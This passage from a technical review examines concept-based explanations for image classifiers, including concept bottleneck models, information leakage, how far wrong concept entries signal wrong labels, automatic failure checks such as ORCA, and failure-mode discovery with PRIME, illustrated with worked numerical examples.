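CRAFT reproduces nine labels in ten, yet its probability error is about the same as a random explanation's. Part of this error may come from scale. If all the rebuilt outputs are ten times too small, the right class still comes first but the probabilities are nearly equal. Scale can't explain all of the error, though, because the rebuilt outputs also rank the classes in the wrong order. Their rank correlation with the model's outputs was 0.366 for the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active units, and below 0.15 for the other six methods.

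Kumar and Ahuja suspect that most of these methods do badly because they find the concepts for a class using only images of that class. For example, directions found using only photographs of pianos are then used to account for the "piano" output on a photograph of a crab. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD also rely on a leftover term that no explanation can show to a user. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as more concepts were allowed, and they soon levelled off. When the task was to estimate people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's explanation was off by 3.7 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6.

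None of the seven is a concept bottleneck model. Kumar and Ahuja exclude inherently interpretable models because an explanation needs no checking when it is the model itself. This holds for a reader who has every score and weight, but the rebuilding error is still worth measuring for a reader who has only a short yes-or-no list.

### A classifier that counts five concepts

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran deletion tests on a bottleneck model with two concept layers on top of CLIP, one for images and one for text. For a photograph and a species name, the model computes how strongly each of 370 concepts is present in the photograph and how strongly each is associated with the name. It sets negative values to zero, multiplies the two numbers for each concept, and adds up the five largest products. It then rescales the sums and chooses the species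 with the largest one as the label. Because the label is computed directly from these products, the explanation can show the five concepts and exactly how much each added to the sum.

The model labels 76.46% of the CUB test photographs correctly. Shi and colleagues ranked the concepts by their contributions and kept or removed the top few. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of concepts drawn at random from those that had contributed positively.

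| Number of concepts | Keep random ones | Keep the top ones | Remove random ones | Remove the top ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.21% | 40.36% | 58.79% | 43.16% |
| 3 | 57.24% | 72.59% | 27.24% | 7.58% |
| 5 | 75.04% | 76.46% | 8.51% | 2.02% |

Keeping only the top five concepts recovers the full accuracy of 76.46%, apparently largely because the model counts only five concepts per species. Shi and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that these concepts capture most of the evidence. If the concepts are ranked for the predicted species, keeping the top five does not change that species' sum. The sums for the other 199 species can only stay the same or fall, because no product is negative. So, ignoring any rescaling, the label cannot change.

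The random control is more informative. Five random contributors keep 75.04%, probably because a typical prediction has only about ten, as Shi and colleagues point out. The top five are sufficient to produce the label, but so are many other sets of five.

The gap is clearer in the removal columns, where taking out the single largest contributor lowers accuracy by 33 points, compared with 18 for a random one. Part of this gap is also arithmetic, since subtracting the largest number from a sum lowers it the most. The tests do establish that the evidence is concentrated, since the model gets most of its labels right with three concepts and hardly any without them. The pattern was similar on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Accuracy there was 79.16% with the top three concepts, 12.87% without them, and 81.74% for the full model.

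A predicted label can depend on the score named "striped chest" even if that score doesn't measure stripes. To test whether the scores match their names, Shi and colleagues raised the scores of all the concepts that an object detector had found in each photograph, and accuracy on CUB rose to 83.16%. When they shuffled which score belonged to which concept, the same procedure reduced accuracy to 53.54%, so the names matter. It is less clear how much of the gain to credit to the concepts. For training images, the object detector had looked only for concepts associated with the true species. If Shi and colleagues annotated the test photographs in the same way, the list of raised concepts was itself a strong hint about the species.

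### Contributions that add up

Most deep networks don't end in a sum of five products, so *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) changes the network itself to make each concept's contribution traceable through any number of layers.

The first change is a sparse autoencoder in the middle of the network. At each position in the image, it represents the activations with a few concepts (at most 8, 16 or 32 out of 8,192 or 16,384) and then rebuilds the activations from them. The rebuilt activations always differ slightly from the originals. In most uses of sparse autoencoders, the later layers still receive the originals, so the concepts leave that difference unexplained. FaCT passes only the rebuilt activations to the later layers, so the image can affect the label only through the concepts.

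The second change concerns the layers. An ordinary layer adds constants, called biases, for which no input is responsible. FaCT uses *B-cos* layers, which have no biases. For inputs *x* and a weight vector *w* of length 1, such a layer computes

output = (*w* · *x*) × |cos(*w*, *x*)|^(*B* − 1),

where the cosine measures how well the inputs line up with the weights. Take *B* = 2, *x* = (3, 4) and *w* = (0.8, 0.6). The weighted sum is 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, the cosine is 4.8/5 = 0.96, and the output is about 4.61. Each input has contributed exactly half of it, 2.304. For any given image, each layer is simply a weighted sum, although the weights differ from image to image. A chain of weighted sums is again a weighted sum, so the final score for "school bus" splits into one number per concept with nothing left over. The same bookkeeping runs backwards from a concept to the pixels that activated it.

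The contributions describe exactly how the output was computed, but they can't be used to predict what the output would be if an input changed. If the second input in the example drops from 4 to 0, the weighted sum is 2.4 and the cosine 0.8, so the output is 1.92. The first input's contribution falls from 2.304 to 1.92 even though that input hasn't changed. "Wheels contributed 10%" therefore doesn't imply that a bus without visible wheels would score 10% lower.

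It therefore made sense for Parchami-Araghi and colleagues to run a deletion test as well. When they removed concepts in order of contribution, both the winning score and the accuracy fell much faster than when they ordered the concepts by approximate importance measures from earlier work. Kumar and Ahuja's objections to deletion apply here, but they apply equally to every ordering, so the comparison is still informative. At one layer, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions because a small set of concepts had contributed to every decision. A report can list these concepts faithfully, but they are of almost no use to the reader because they are the same for every image. The redesign lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%.

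In one example, the network labels a picture of basketball as volleyball. Four concepts contributed to both the basketball and volleyball scores. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe them as balls, jerseys, a person in a shirt, and limbs, based on the images that activate them most strongly. They also used an automatic method to name each concept, and the best of its top three suggestions were "balls", "jerseys", "rugby" and "flexible". A report that listed "rugby" among the reasons for "volleyball" would give the concept's contribution correctly but name the concept misleadingly.

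### How a correct score can carry another concept

Exact contributions show how much a score mattered, but the score often contains more information than its name suggests, a problem called *leakage*. The saliency maps of Margeloiu and colleagues were an early sign of it. In follow-up work, Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) showed that graded concept scores let a label predictor pick up information about other concepts or about the label. Havasi and colleagues (2022) linked leakage to concept lists that don't fully determine the label.

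Suppose four equally common species differ in two features, a striped chest and a crest, and the concept list includes only the stripes. The detector gives these scores, and the report counts 0.5 or more as "detected":

| | Crest | No crest |
|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Plain chest | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Every entry in every report is correct. From the yes-or-no entry alone, nobody could name the species more than half the time. But the label predictor uses the "striped chest" score, which also carries information about the crest. If it picks the species whose usual score is nearest, which a linear predictor can do, it is always right.

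Joint training can produce such scores because it minimises two losses at once. The concept loss pushes the scores of all striped birds towards 1, while the label loss pushes the scores of crested and uncrested birds apart. Scores of 0.9 and 0.7 are a compromise that loses little accuracy on stripes. In sequential training, the label loss doesn't affect the concept scores. Crested birds may still get slightly higher stripe scores, perhaps because they tend to be photographed from the front, and the label predictor can then use the difference. In independent training, the label predictor is trained only on clean annotations, so it doesn't learn to associate 0.7 and 0.9 with different labels.

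*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives definitions using mutual information *I*, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *Cᵢ* be the true value of concept *i*, *Ĉᵢ* the model's score for that concept, and *Y* the label.

- *Inter-concept leakage*: *I*(*Ĉᵢ*; *Cⱼ*) > *I*(*Cᵢ*; *Cⱼ*) for some other concept *j*.
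- *Task leakage*: *I*(*Ĉᵢ*; *Y*) > *I*(*Cᵢ*; *Y*).

If stripes and crests are independent, knowing whether a bird has stripes gives 0 bits about its crest, whereas the stripe score gives 1. Knowing whether it has stripes gives 1 bit about its species, whereas the score gives 2. So both kinds are present here.

Leakage can also make an accurate correction produce a wrong label. A striped bird without a crest scores 0.7 for stripes and gets the right label. A person looks at the chest, sees stripes and sets the score to 1. This is accurate, but it erases the information about the crest that the old score carried. The nearest usual score is now 0.9, so the label switches to the crested species.

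Havasi and colleagues proposed predicting the label from the rounded values. In the example, this stops the leak completely, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

### Remove it or use it

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage is a flaw in the design. Training requires that each concept can be predicted from its representation, but it doesn't require the representation to exclude other information. The narrow layer limits only the number of representations, so in the extreme case a single concept's representation could encode the entire image and still satisfy the training objective.

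To fix this, they add a penalty to training. A small additional predictor estimates the score from the true concept alone, and the penalty applies to any deviation of the main network from that estimate. This pushes the scores of all striped birds toward one value (+3 in their experiments) and those of all plain birds toward another (−3), with some added noise. Scores such as 0.9 and 0.7 would incur a high penalty. Formally, the penalty reduces *I*(*Zⱼ*; *X* | *Cⱼ*), the information that the representation *Zⱼ* holds about the image *X* once the concept *Cⱼ* is known.

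To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some features off the concept list and trained classifiers to recover them, first from the true concepts alone and then from the concepts and the representations together. On MPI3D, a set of images of simple objects, an ordinary bottleneck's representations removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about a relevant omitted feature, compared with 35.0% for a network with no concept layer. With the strictest penalty, the figure was 0.0%. On Shapes3D, another synthetic dataset, an ordinary bottleneck's representations also removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, which is irrelevant to the task.

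The penalty has a more striking effect on label accuracy. On MPI3D, the ordinary bottleneck predicted every concept and 99.9% of the labels correctly. Under the strictest penalty, the concepts were still all correct, but label accuracy fell to 24.9%. The listed concepts are weak predictors of the label in this task, so most of the ordinary bottleneck's label accuracy must have come from unlisted information. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard the drop as a loss, since the remaining predictions rely less on unlisted information.

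MPI3D is an extreme case, because the researchers chose which features to leave out. On CUB, with concepts from twelve of the 27 attribute groups, the strictest penalty lowered label accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5% but lowered the leakage figure only from 3.8% to 2.4%. Each of these figures has an uncertainty of about one point. Either CUB had less leakage to remove, or the method removed less of it.

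Espinosa Zarlenga thinks the field is wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every feature a task will need. When a list is incomplete, *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) is above zero, which means the image contains information about the label that even perfect concept values lack. No amount of training lets a model without leakage use this information. People who need accurate labels won't accept that, so they will either use a concept model with some leakage or not use one.

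On this view, it matters where the extra information is stored. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if each concept's representation can be split into a part that carries the concept, which an intervention changes, and a remainder that carries information missing from the concept list. To encourage this split, he adds a second label loss to the training, computed after setting every concept to its true value. This loss penalizes wrong labels predicted from the corrected concepts, which discourages the model from storing the extra information where corrections would erase it.

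Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on CUB with only 22 concepts. In one model, the label predictor could freely use 500 unnamed activations in addition to the 22 concept scores. Trained with the additional loss, this model identified the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck. The two models detected the concepts about equally well (93.7 and 93.9, where 100 is perfect ranking), and correcting the first model's concepts improved its labels. Without the additional loss, large models of this kind hardly responded to corrections. He accepts that leakage can do this damage but denies that it necessarily does.

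He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models' label predictors. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, compared with 4.45 for two independently trained bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting point. He asks why, if one of the first two models counts as interpretable, the other should not.

The five largest weights may not make up most of the total. Suppose five named concepts each have a weight of 1 and the 500 unnamed activations each have a weight of 0.05. If all of them are fully active, the named concepts contribute 5 and the unnamed activations 25, yet the overlap in the top five is still perfect. A sufficiency test that keeps the 22 concepts and drops the 500 activations would directly measure how much the prediction depends on the unnamed activations. The accuracies already suggest that the leaky model relies heavily on them, since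 for at least a quarter of the photographs it was right and the independent bottleneck was wrong.

Espinosa Zarlenga's reply to such worries is that with an incomplete list, no model can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. This seems to conflate explaining a prediction with explaining what makes a bird a particular species. The independent bottleneck can explain why it predicted a Savannah sparrow, because its label depends only on the 22 scores, even though the list lacks the features needed to explain why a bird is one. His case is much stronger for someone who wants accurate labels with some indication of the reasons, since a fully traceable classifier that is wrong half the time isn't much use. But the distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants to catch errors by checking the list.

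The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, an extra variable for relevant information outside the list, so that each named variable can encode only its own concept. This is close to Espinosa Zarlenga's idea of benign leakage. A report from such a model could show how much the unlisted information contributed to the label, and a reader would see when it contributed more than the listed concepts.

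### Taking the list for the whole reason

Without such a line, a reader can't tell how much the list leaves out. Suppose the classifier of the four species is given a photo of a striped bird without a crest, but a twig behind its head looks like one. The stripe score is 0.9, and the classifier labels the bird as the crested species. The report's only entry is "striped chest: detected". The reader carefully checks the chest, finds the stripes and accepts the label. The error came from the apparent crest, which the report doesn't mention. Because the one entry is correct, the reader may well trust the label more than they would have without a report.

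The opposite mistake is to reject a correct label because a listed concept is wrong. A model with 500 extra, unnamed activations may miss the stripes and still use those activations to recognise the Savannah sparrow from its general appearance. A reader who believes the label depends on the stripes would then seem to have good reason to overrule it.

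## What a wrong concept says about a single prediction

Both mistakes are possible because the concepts and the label are not always right or wrong together. A wrong concept can be near-proof that the label is wrong, no evidence at all, or anything in between.

### The four cases

| Label | List | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Right | No wrong entry | The classifier worked as intended, as far as the list can show |
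| Right | Some wrong entry | The error was too small to change the label, another error cancelled it, or the label doesn't depend on that concept |
| Wrong | Some wrong entry | The error may have caused the wrong label |
| Wrong | No wrong entry | The cause is something the list doesn't show |

A reader who can't tell the two sparrows apart knows only what is in the middle column. After finding a wrong entry, the reader still has to judge whether the label is more likely right or wrong.

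It is easy to find cases where a classifier gets the label right but some concepts wrong. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), a standard network correctly labelled photographs of trucks and recognised their wheels and long, rectangular shape, but it struggled to identify text on the trucks and to tell the concepts "metallic" and "tail" apart.

A prediction can also be wrong when the concepts reported for it are right. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) found a similar pattern in multimodal language models, which give written reasons instead of a concept list. It sorts their answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the reasons are valid. Training the models on examples of reasoning raised the share of right answers with valid reasons from 32.9% to 58.9%, averaged over four models, but some wrong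 answers still came with valid reasons. For a concept list, the cause may be leakage or a feature missing from the list, such as a twig that looks like a crest.

Even when the label and every listed concept are correct, the prediction may rest on the wrong evidence. *VIGOR* (2026), a test for multimodal language models, describes a model that correctly mentions traffic lights but relies on other parts of the picture.

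### When one correction changes the label

If the label predictor adds up weighted concepts, a reader who knows the weights can work out whether one wrong entry was enough to change the label. Let *c*ₖ be +1 if the list marks concept *k* as detected and −1 if not, and let *w*ₖ be its weight. The total is

*s* = Σ *w*ₖ*c*ₖ,

and a positive total means label A, a negative one label B. Flipping concept *k* replaces its contribution *w*ₖ*c*ₖ with −*w*ₖ*c*ₖ, so the new total is *s* − 2*w*ₖ*c*ₖ. The label changes only if this reverses the sign of *s*. For that, the contribution must have the same sign as *s* and be more than half its size.

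If three concepts have weights 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5 and values +1, +1 and −1, the weighted sum is 1.2 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the label is A.

| Entries flipped | New total | Label |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.9 | B |
| Second | −0.1 | B |
| Third | 2.5 | A |
| First and second | −2.5 | B |
| First and third | 0.1 | A |
| Second and third | 0.9 | A |

An error in the first or second entry could have produced label A, but an error in the third could not, since correcting it only strengthens the case for A. Suppose the first and third entries are both wrong and the reader notices only the first. Correcting it changes the label to B, although correcting both would have left it at A. A reader who stops after finding one error may therefore overturn a correct label.

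If the label predictor is always right when it receives the true concept values, correcting every wrong entry produces the right label and so shows whether the original prediction was correct. This is a strong condition, because the listed concepts must be enough to determine the label and the reader must find every error.

When scores are graded, identical lists of concepts can come with different labels. With scores of +0.1, +0.2 and −0.9, the total is 0.12 + 0.16 − 0.45 = −0.17, so the label is B. If A is the right label, the classifier is wrong even though every entry in the list may be correct. The detector found the first two concepts but scored them too low. In the interface of Bogani and colleagues, a reader who agrees that the first concept is present cannot raise its score from +0.1 to +1, because a click would set it to −1.

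The flip test also shows why large weights are risky. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* replaces the weighted sum with a comparison between the whole list of scores and a typical list for each class. As the researchers moved more of the scores to the wrong side of 0.5, this model kept its accuracy better than logistic regression did. They suggest that errors in single concepts are less likely to dominate the result. But this also makes a wrong entry weaker evidence of a wrong label, because more errors leave the label unchanged.

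### How much a wrong entry should count

Most reports don't give the weights. A reader can still go by how often wrong entries accompany wrong labels, if somebody has measured it. Assume, purely for illustration, that a classifier is right 80% of the time, and that a reader can see at least one wrong concept in 90% of its wrong predictions and 50% of its right ones. Out of 100 predictions, we would expect:

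| | Visible error | No visible error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Label right | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The chance that the label is wrong rises from 20% to 31% (18/58) when the concept list has a visible error, and falls to about 5% (2/42) when it has none. In this example, a clean list is more informative than a wrong entry, because wrong predictions rarely have clean lists, whereas half of the right predictions have a list with an error.

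Even when the list contains a visible error, the label is right more than two-thirds of the time. Suppose there are only two possible labels, and a reader switches to the other one whenever a concept is wrong. The reader would correct 18 wrong predictions but change 40 right ones, and so be right 58% of the time, compared with 80% for someone who ignored the list. It would make more sense to treat the error as a reason to examine the bird more closely.

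Switching to another label improves accuracy only if the predicted label is more likely wrong than right. For this to hold at 80% accuracy, visible errors would have to be more than four times as common in wrong predictions as in right ones. If 90% of wrong predictions contain a visible error, fewer than 22.5% of right predictions could contain one.

The signal vanishes completely when visible errors are equally common in both groups. If they appear in a share *q* of all wrong predictions and the same share *q* of all right ones, the chance of a wrong label after seeing one is

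0.2*q* / (0.2*q* + 0.8*q*) = 0.2,

which is what it was before. This holds however small or large *q* is. A detector that makes an error in nearly every report is useless as a warning, but so is one whose rare errors have nothing to do with the label.

*Toward Low-Latency Vision-Language Models with Doubly-Correct Predictions in Egocentric Visual Understanding* (2026) examines a network that labels actions in first-person videos, and checks whether a heat map of its evidence picks out the object being handled. On one collection of kitchen videos, the heat map did so for 27.2% of the right predictions, and the published rates imply about 25.5% for the wrong ones. On a second collection, the shares were 16.5% and about 16.8%. Checking these heat maps would therefore have revealed almost nothing about whether a label was right.

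The same network did much better on another check, this time of whether it had found the object in the right frames. This check is closer to a concept report, since the answer for each frame is just "present" or "absent". On the kitchen videos, about 96% of the right predictions and 71% of the wrong ones passed. Few predictions failed, but about 94% of those that did were wrong, compared with 65% of all predictions. So it matters a great deal which part of an explanation a reader checks. It also matters which model produced the explanation. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* compared the share of valid reasons among right answers with the share among wrong answers, and the difference varied from model to model.

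### The sparrow detector's errors

Bogani and colleagues published error rates for each concept in their sparrow classifier, measured on the 59 test photographs. *Precision* is the share of "detected" entries that are correct, and *recall* is the share of present concepts that the detector finds. The last column follows from these two rates and the number of birds with each concept.

| Name in the report | Annotation the detector learned from | Precision | Recall | Wrong entries out of 59 |
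|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | Striped breast | 0.54 | 0.97 | 26 |
| Warm-coloured chest | Buff breast | 0.67 | 0.97 | 15 |
| White throat | White throat | 0.82 | 0.77 | 12 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | Buff nape | 0.41 | 0.59 | 36 |
| Plain sides | Solid belly | 0.93 | 0.45 | 17 |
| Crested head | Brown crown | 0.50 | 0.30 | 30 |

The F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) is 0.64 when pooled over the six concepts. About 136 of the 354 entries are wrong, an average of 2.3 per photograph, yet the classifier gets 81.4% of the labels right.

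The design of the label predictor explains much of this. Since CUB's annotations describe species, and Bogani and colleagues chose six concepts on which the two species differ, the label predictor received only two different lists in training, each the exact opposite of the other. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights, which they used, then gives all six weights the same size. So the label is in effect a vote, in which each concept counts according to the strength of its score. (This is also why the label predictor's perfect accuracy on annotated concepts is unimpressive: it only had to tell two lists apart.)

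With yes-or-no values, one wrong entry would leave the vote at five to one, and three would produce a tie. Six independent detectors, each right 62% of the time, would give the right label about 71% of the time with ties broken at random. The difference between 71% and 81.4% probably comes from the graded scores, which let clear detections outweigh doubtful ones. Graded scores also allow a single strong error to decide the label, as in the flip test.

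The published rates also limit how much can be learned from a wrong entry. The eyebrow entry alone is wrong in 36 photographs, but only 11 labels are wrong, so at least 25 of the 48 right labels came with a wrong entry. When at least one entry is wrong, the chance of a wrong label is at most 11/36, or 31%, compared with 19% for all photographs. This upper limit matches the result of the invented example by coincidence, but the match suggests that the assumed numbers were not too pessimistic.

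Some entries are weaker evidence than others. The detector reports a striped chest in 54 of the 59 photographs, including 25 of the 29 Le Conte's sparrows. Since the classifier mislabelled only 11 birds, a reader who rejected every Le Conte's label that came with false stripes would reject at least 14 correct labels.

These counts are based on the species annotations, which may not match what a reader sees in the photograph. For their user study, Bogani and colleagues chose photographs of birds with all the relevant features in view and annotated them by hand. Where the label was right, they found at most two wrong entries per photograph.

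The concept names are another source of error, as the second column of the table shows. Bogani and colleagues renamed some concepts to make them easier to interpret. The detector now called "crested head" learned from annotations of brown crowns, but a crown is the top of a bird's head, while a crest is a tuft of raised feathers. The one called "warm-coloured eyebrow" learned from annotations of the nape, the back of the neck. If a bird has a brown crown but no crest, the entry "crested head: detected" will look wrong even though the detector did what it learned to do. Such an error is poor evidence about the label because it comes from the concept's name.

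### Automatic checks

A program can also compare the concepts with the label, without anyone looking at the photograph. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version of this check. Its concepts have no human names. Each pair of classes has one concept, defined as whatever images of those two classes share and images of other classes lack. CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, has 45 such pairs, and each class belongs to nine of them. A layer added to the trained network detects the 45 concepts. A prediction of "dog" passes the check if the layer detects exactly the nine concepts that involve dogs.

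| Collection | Right, all predictions | Share that pass | Right, if passed | Right, if failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89% | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92% | 70% | 99% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59% | 84% | 65% | 30% |

For CIFAR-100, a match of 98% was enough. On CIFAR-10, failing the check is strong evidence of a wrong label, raising its probability from 11% to 52%. But more than half of the network's mistakes pass the check. The label and the concepts come from the same activations, so an image that produces a wrong label can easily produce wrong concepts that match it.

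Nanda and colleagues then asked whether the check could also explain mistakes. They showed 344 of the CIFAR-10 images to 150 crowd workers, for one second each, and asked for the category. Among images that failed the check, 75.4% of those where no category got more than half the votes had fewer than six detected concepts, compared with 47.7% of the rest. (These percentages appear to be calculated as if the groups with few and with many detected concepts were equally large.) So when few concepts are detected, the picture itself is often hard to recognise.

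Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that this explains only a small part of the errors. Images with fewer than six detected concepts make up 0.7% of the test set and account for about 4% of the network's mistakes. Images with wrong predictions that passed the check were about as hard for people as those that failed it. Human accuracy was 83.7% on the images that passed and roughly 83% to 85% on those that failed.

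Classifiers already provide a simpler warning signal, the probability they assign to their own label. Nanda and colleagues adjusted these probabilities with a standard method and set a threshold that accepted the same share of predictions as the concept check. The accepted predictions were about equally accurate under both methods. The concept check was better against adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to change its label. On CIFAR-10, an attacker had to change the image about fifteen times as much to get past the concept check as to get past the probability threshold, and people could usually see the larger change. On CIFAR-100, however, about half of the ordinary attacks got past the concept check.

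*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) returns to named concepts. Its method, ORCA, uses CLIP and a list of *K* concepts for each category, such as "humps on back" for camels. ORCA scores the image against the concepts of all categories and keeps the *K* highest. It predicts the category with the most concepts in this top *K*, and its confidence is the fraction of the top *K* that belongs to that category. If seven of the top ten concepts belong to "ship", the confidence is 0.7. A second version gives higher-ranked concepts more weight. With *K* = 3, the weights are about 0.44, 0.35 and 0.22, so a category that holds first and third place gets a confidence of about 0.65, and one that holds second and third gets about 0.56.

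In one ORCA example, plain CLIP confidently classifies a ship near a road as an automobile. The top concepts include "road vehicle" and "four wheels" from the automobile list but also "cargo area" and "trailer" from the truck list, so ORCA's confidence is low. The low confidence comes from this mixture of categories, not from detecting that the ship has no wheels. If the top concepts all belonged to one wrong category, ORCA would give the mistake full confidence.

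To compare confidence scores, Nguyen and colleagues set each score's threshold so that 95% of correct predictions pass, then measured how many wrong ones also pass. They also report the AUROC, the chance (in percent) that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table gives results for one of their two CLIP networks on ImageNet and on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images.

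| Method | Wrong predictions that pass (ImageNet / EuroSAT) | AUROC | Labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, plain confidence | 72.9% / 80.2% | 79.4 / 76.4 | 58.4% / 41.1% |
| Averaged concept scores, plain confidence | 71.3% / 77.5% | 80.8 / 73.9 | 63.2% / 48.5% |
| ORCA, counting | 69.2% / 77.8% | 80.8 / 76.2 | 63.0% / 49.7% |
| ORCA, weighted by rank | 71.7% / 71.3% | 80.9 / 77.6 | 63.2% / 50.0% |

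Nguyen and colleagues report that ORCA reduces the share of wrong predictions that pass by 3.7% on ImageNet and 9% on EuroSAT. These are percentage points. The share falls from 72.9% to 69.2% on ImageNet and from 80.2% to 71.3% on EuroSAT, which are relative reductions of about 5% and 11%, so roughly seven in ten wrong predictions still pass. The two results come from different versions of ORCA.

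Plain CLIP is not quite a fair baseline for ORCA, because ORCA also changes the labels and therefore makes different mistakes. The second row is fairer, because it uses the same concepts and gets nearly the same share of labels right. On ImageNet, ORCA's advantage over it shrinks to 2 points for the counting version and disappears for the rank-weighted version, and the AUROC hardly changes. On EuroSAT, the rank-weighted version keeps a 6-point advantage and also has a higher AUROC. Results with the other CLIP network were mixed. On a second satellite collection, the counting version let through 90.4% of the wrong predictions, compared with 87.0% for plain confidence.

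Uncertainty in the concept scores may also signal a wrong prediction. *Concept-SAE* (2025) treats each score as a probability and computes its entropy, which is 1 bit for a score of 0.5 and about 0.47 bits for 0.9. Wrong predictions had higher average entropy than correct ones at every layer examined. Entropy could reveal weak detections that a yes-or-no list hides, but not a detector that is confidently wrong about the stripes.

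The comparisons by Nanda and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues use concepts in place of plain confidence. But two signals with the same accuracy may flag different mistakes, so a reader could use both. It would be more useful to test whether, among predictions with the same confidence, those with a wrong concept are wrong more often.

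## Finding recurring failures from concept lists

A wrong entry is often weak evidence about one label, but the lists from a thousand photographs can reveal a kind of image on which the classifier errs unusually often. Such a kind of image is a failure mode. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines it by comparing error rates *e* within one class. An attribute marks a systematic failure if

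*e*(images with the attribute) ≫ *e*(images without it).

Anyone who has the lists and the true labels can look for such attributes by counting.

### Counting errors with and without a concept

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs of Savannah sparrows and gets 200 of them wrong. (The numbers are invented.)

| Concepts on the list | Photographs | Wrong | Error rate | Error rate on new photographs |
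|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 20% |
| Twig | 700 | 140 | 20% | 20% |
| Dry grass | 250 | 90 | 36% | 35% |
| Dry grass, bird seen from behind | 40 | 24 | 60% | 54% |
| Lichen, clouds | 20 | 10 | 50% | 21% |

Twigs appear in 70% of the misclassified photographs and 70% of the correctly classified ones, so they don't help predict errors, though someone who looks only at the errors will notice them. Dry grass is a better predictor, even though it appears in fewer of the misclassified photographs (45%), because it appears in only 20% of the correctly classified ones. The error rate in photographs without dry grass is just under 15%.

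The last row is a false pattern. A hundred concepts form 4,950 pairs. Even if a pair is unrelated to the errors, a group of 20 photographs with that pair will contain ten or more errors about 0.26% of the time. So if every pair had 20 photographs, we would expect about 13 pairs to look this bad by chance. The 161,700 combinations of three concepts allow even more false patterns.

The remedy is to test each pattern on photographs not used in the search, where patterns that arose by chance fall back to about 20%. Real patterns usually shrink a little too, because the search tends to pick groups that happened to do worse than usual. Counting cannot reveal a failure that hardly appears in the photographs, a limit that *GH-ESD* (2025) considers inherent to this kind of search.

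### Searching combinations of tags

Several earlier methods grouped errors first and then named the groups. Domino (2022) groups misclassified images that lie close together in CLIP's embedding space, then picks a phrase that fits the group. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) reports that when Domino was run on photographs of foxes, its descriptions included "a photo of the titanic sinking" and "a photo of oil shale".

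PRIME starts with the names. A separate tagging model, RAM, lists what it finds in each image. For each class, PRIME discards rare tags, which leaves about a hundred, and tries every combination of up to four. A combination counts as a failure mode if it meets three conditions:

- At least *s* images of the class have all the tags.
- Accuracy on these images is at least *a* percentage points below the accuracy for the whole class.
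- Dropping any one tag gives an easier group, by at least 10 points for pairs, 5 for triples and 2.5 for sets of four.

The last condition keeps unnecessary concepts out of the description. For example, if apes hanging from branches are hard to classify, "sky" is added only if it makes them even harder to classify.

On Living17, a collection of 88,400 animal photographs in 17 classes, with *s* = 30 and *a* = 30, PRIME found 132 failure modes in under five minutes. For apes, the classifier was right 86.23% of the time, but only 41.88% of the time for black apes hanging from a branch. On new images, the same tags gave these accuracies:

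| Tags | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Black | 73.21% |
| Hang | 70.09% |
| Branch | 69.23% |
| Hang, branch | 56.33% |
| Hang, black | 56.25% |
| Branch, black | 54.67% |
| Hang, branch, black | 41.18% |

A search limited to single tags would have missed most of this.

At least one of the 132 is probably due to luck. If 30 ape photographs are no harder than the rest, the chance that the classifier gets at least 14 of them wrong, which is what a 30-point drop requires, is about 1 in 70,000. But a hundred tags allow about four million combinations of up to four, so if each had that chance, about 60 would show such a drop by luck. Most combinations match far fewer than 30 images and many overlap, so the actual number should be much lower.

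The test on new images supports this. About 86% of the modes still showed a drop of at least 25 points. But the published list for cats includes the pair "hide" and "stand" with an accuracy of 82.5%, only 7 points below the class accuracy of 89.58%, although the search required a 30-point drop. If 82.5% is the accuracy on new images, as seems likely, this pattern was mostly due to chance.

Rezaei and colleagues also ran PRIME on a classifier of young and old faces that they had deliberately biased towards young women and old men. The classifier was 80% accurate on young faces overall, but 32% accurate on those tagged "beard" and 40% on those tagged "man" and "microphone". So PRIME can recover a known bias.

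RAM's tags are imperfect, with precision averaging about 87% and recall about 82% on 100 butterfly photographs. A tag also isn't tied to the animal, so "white" may refer to the fox or to a wall behind it. A combination of tags describes where the classifier fails without explaining why. Black apes on branches may be hard to classify because of the pose, the dark fur against the light, or the particular species that hang from branches, and each cause would call for different new training images.

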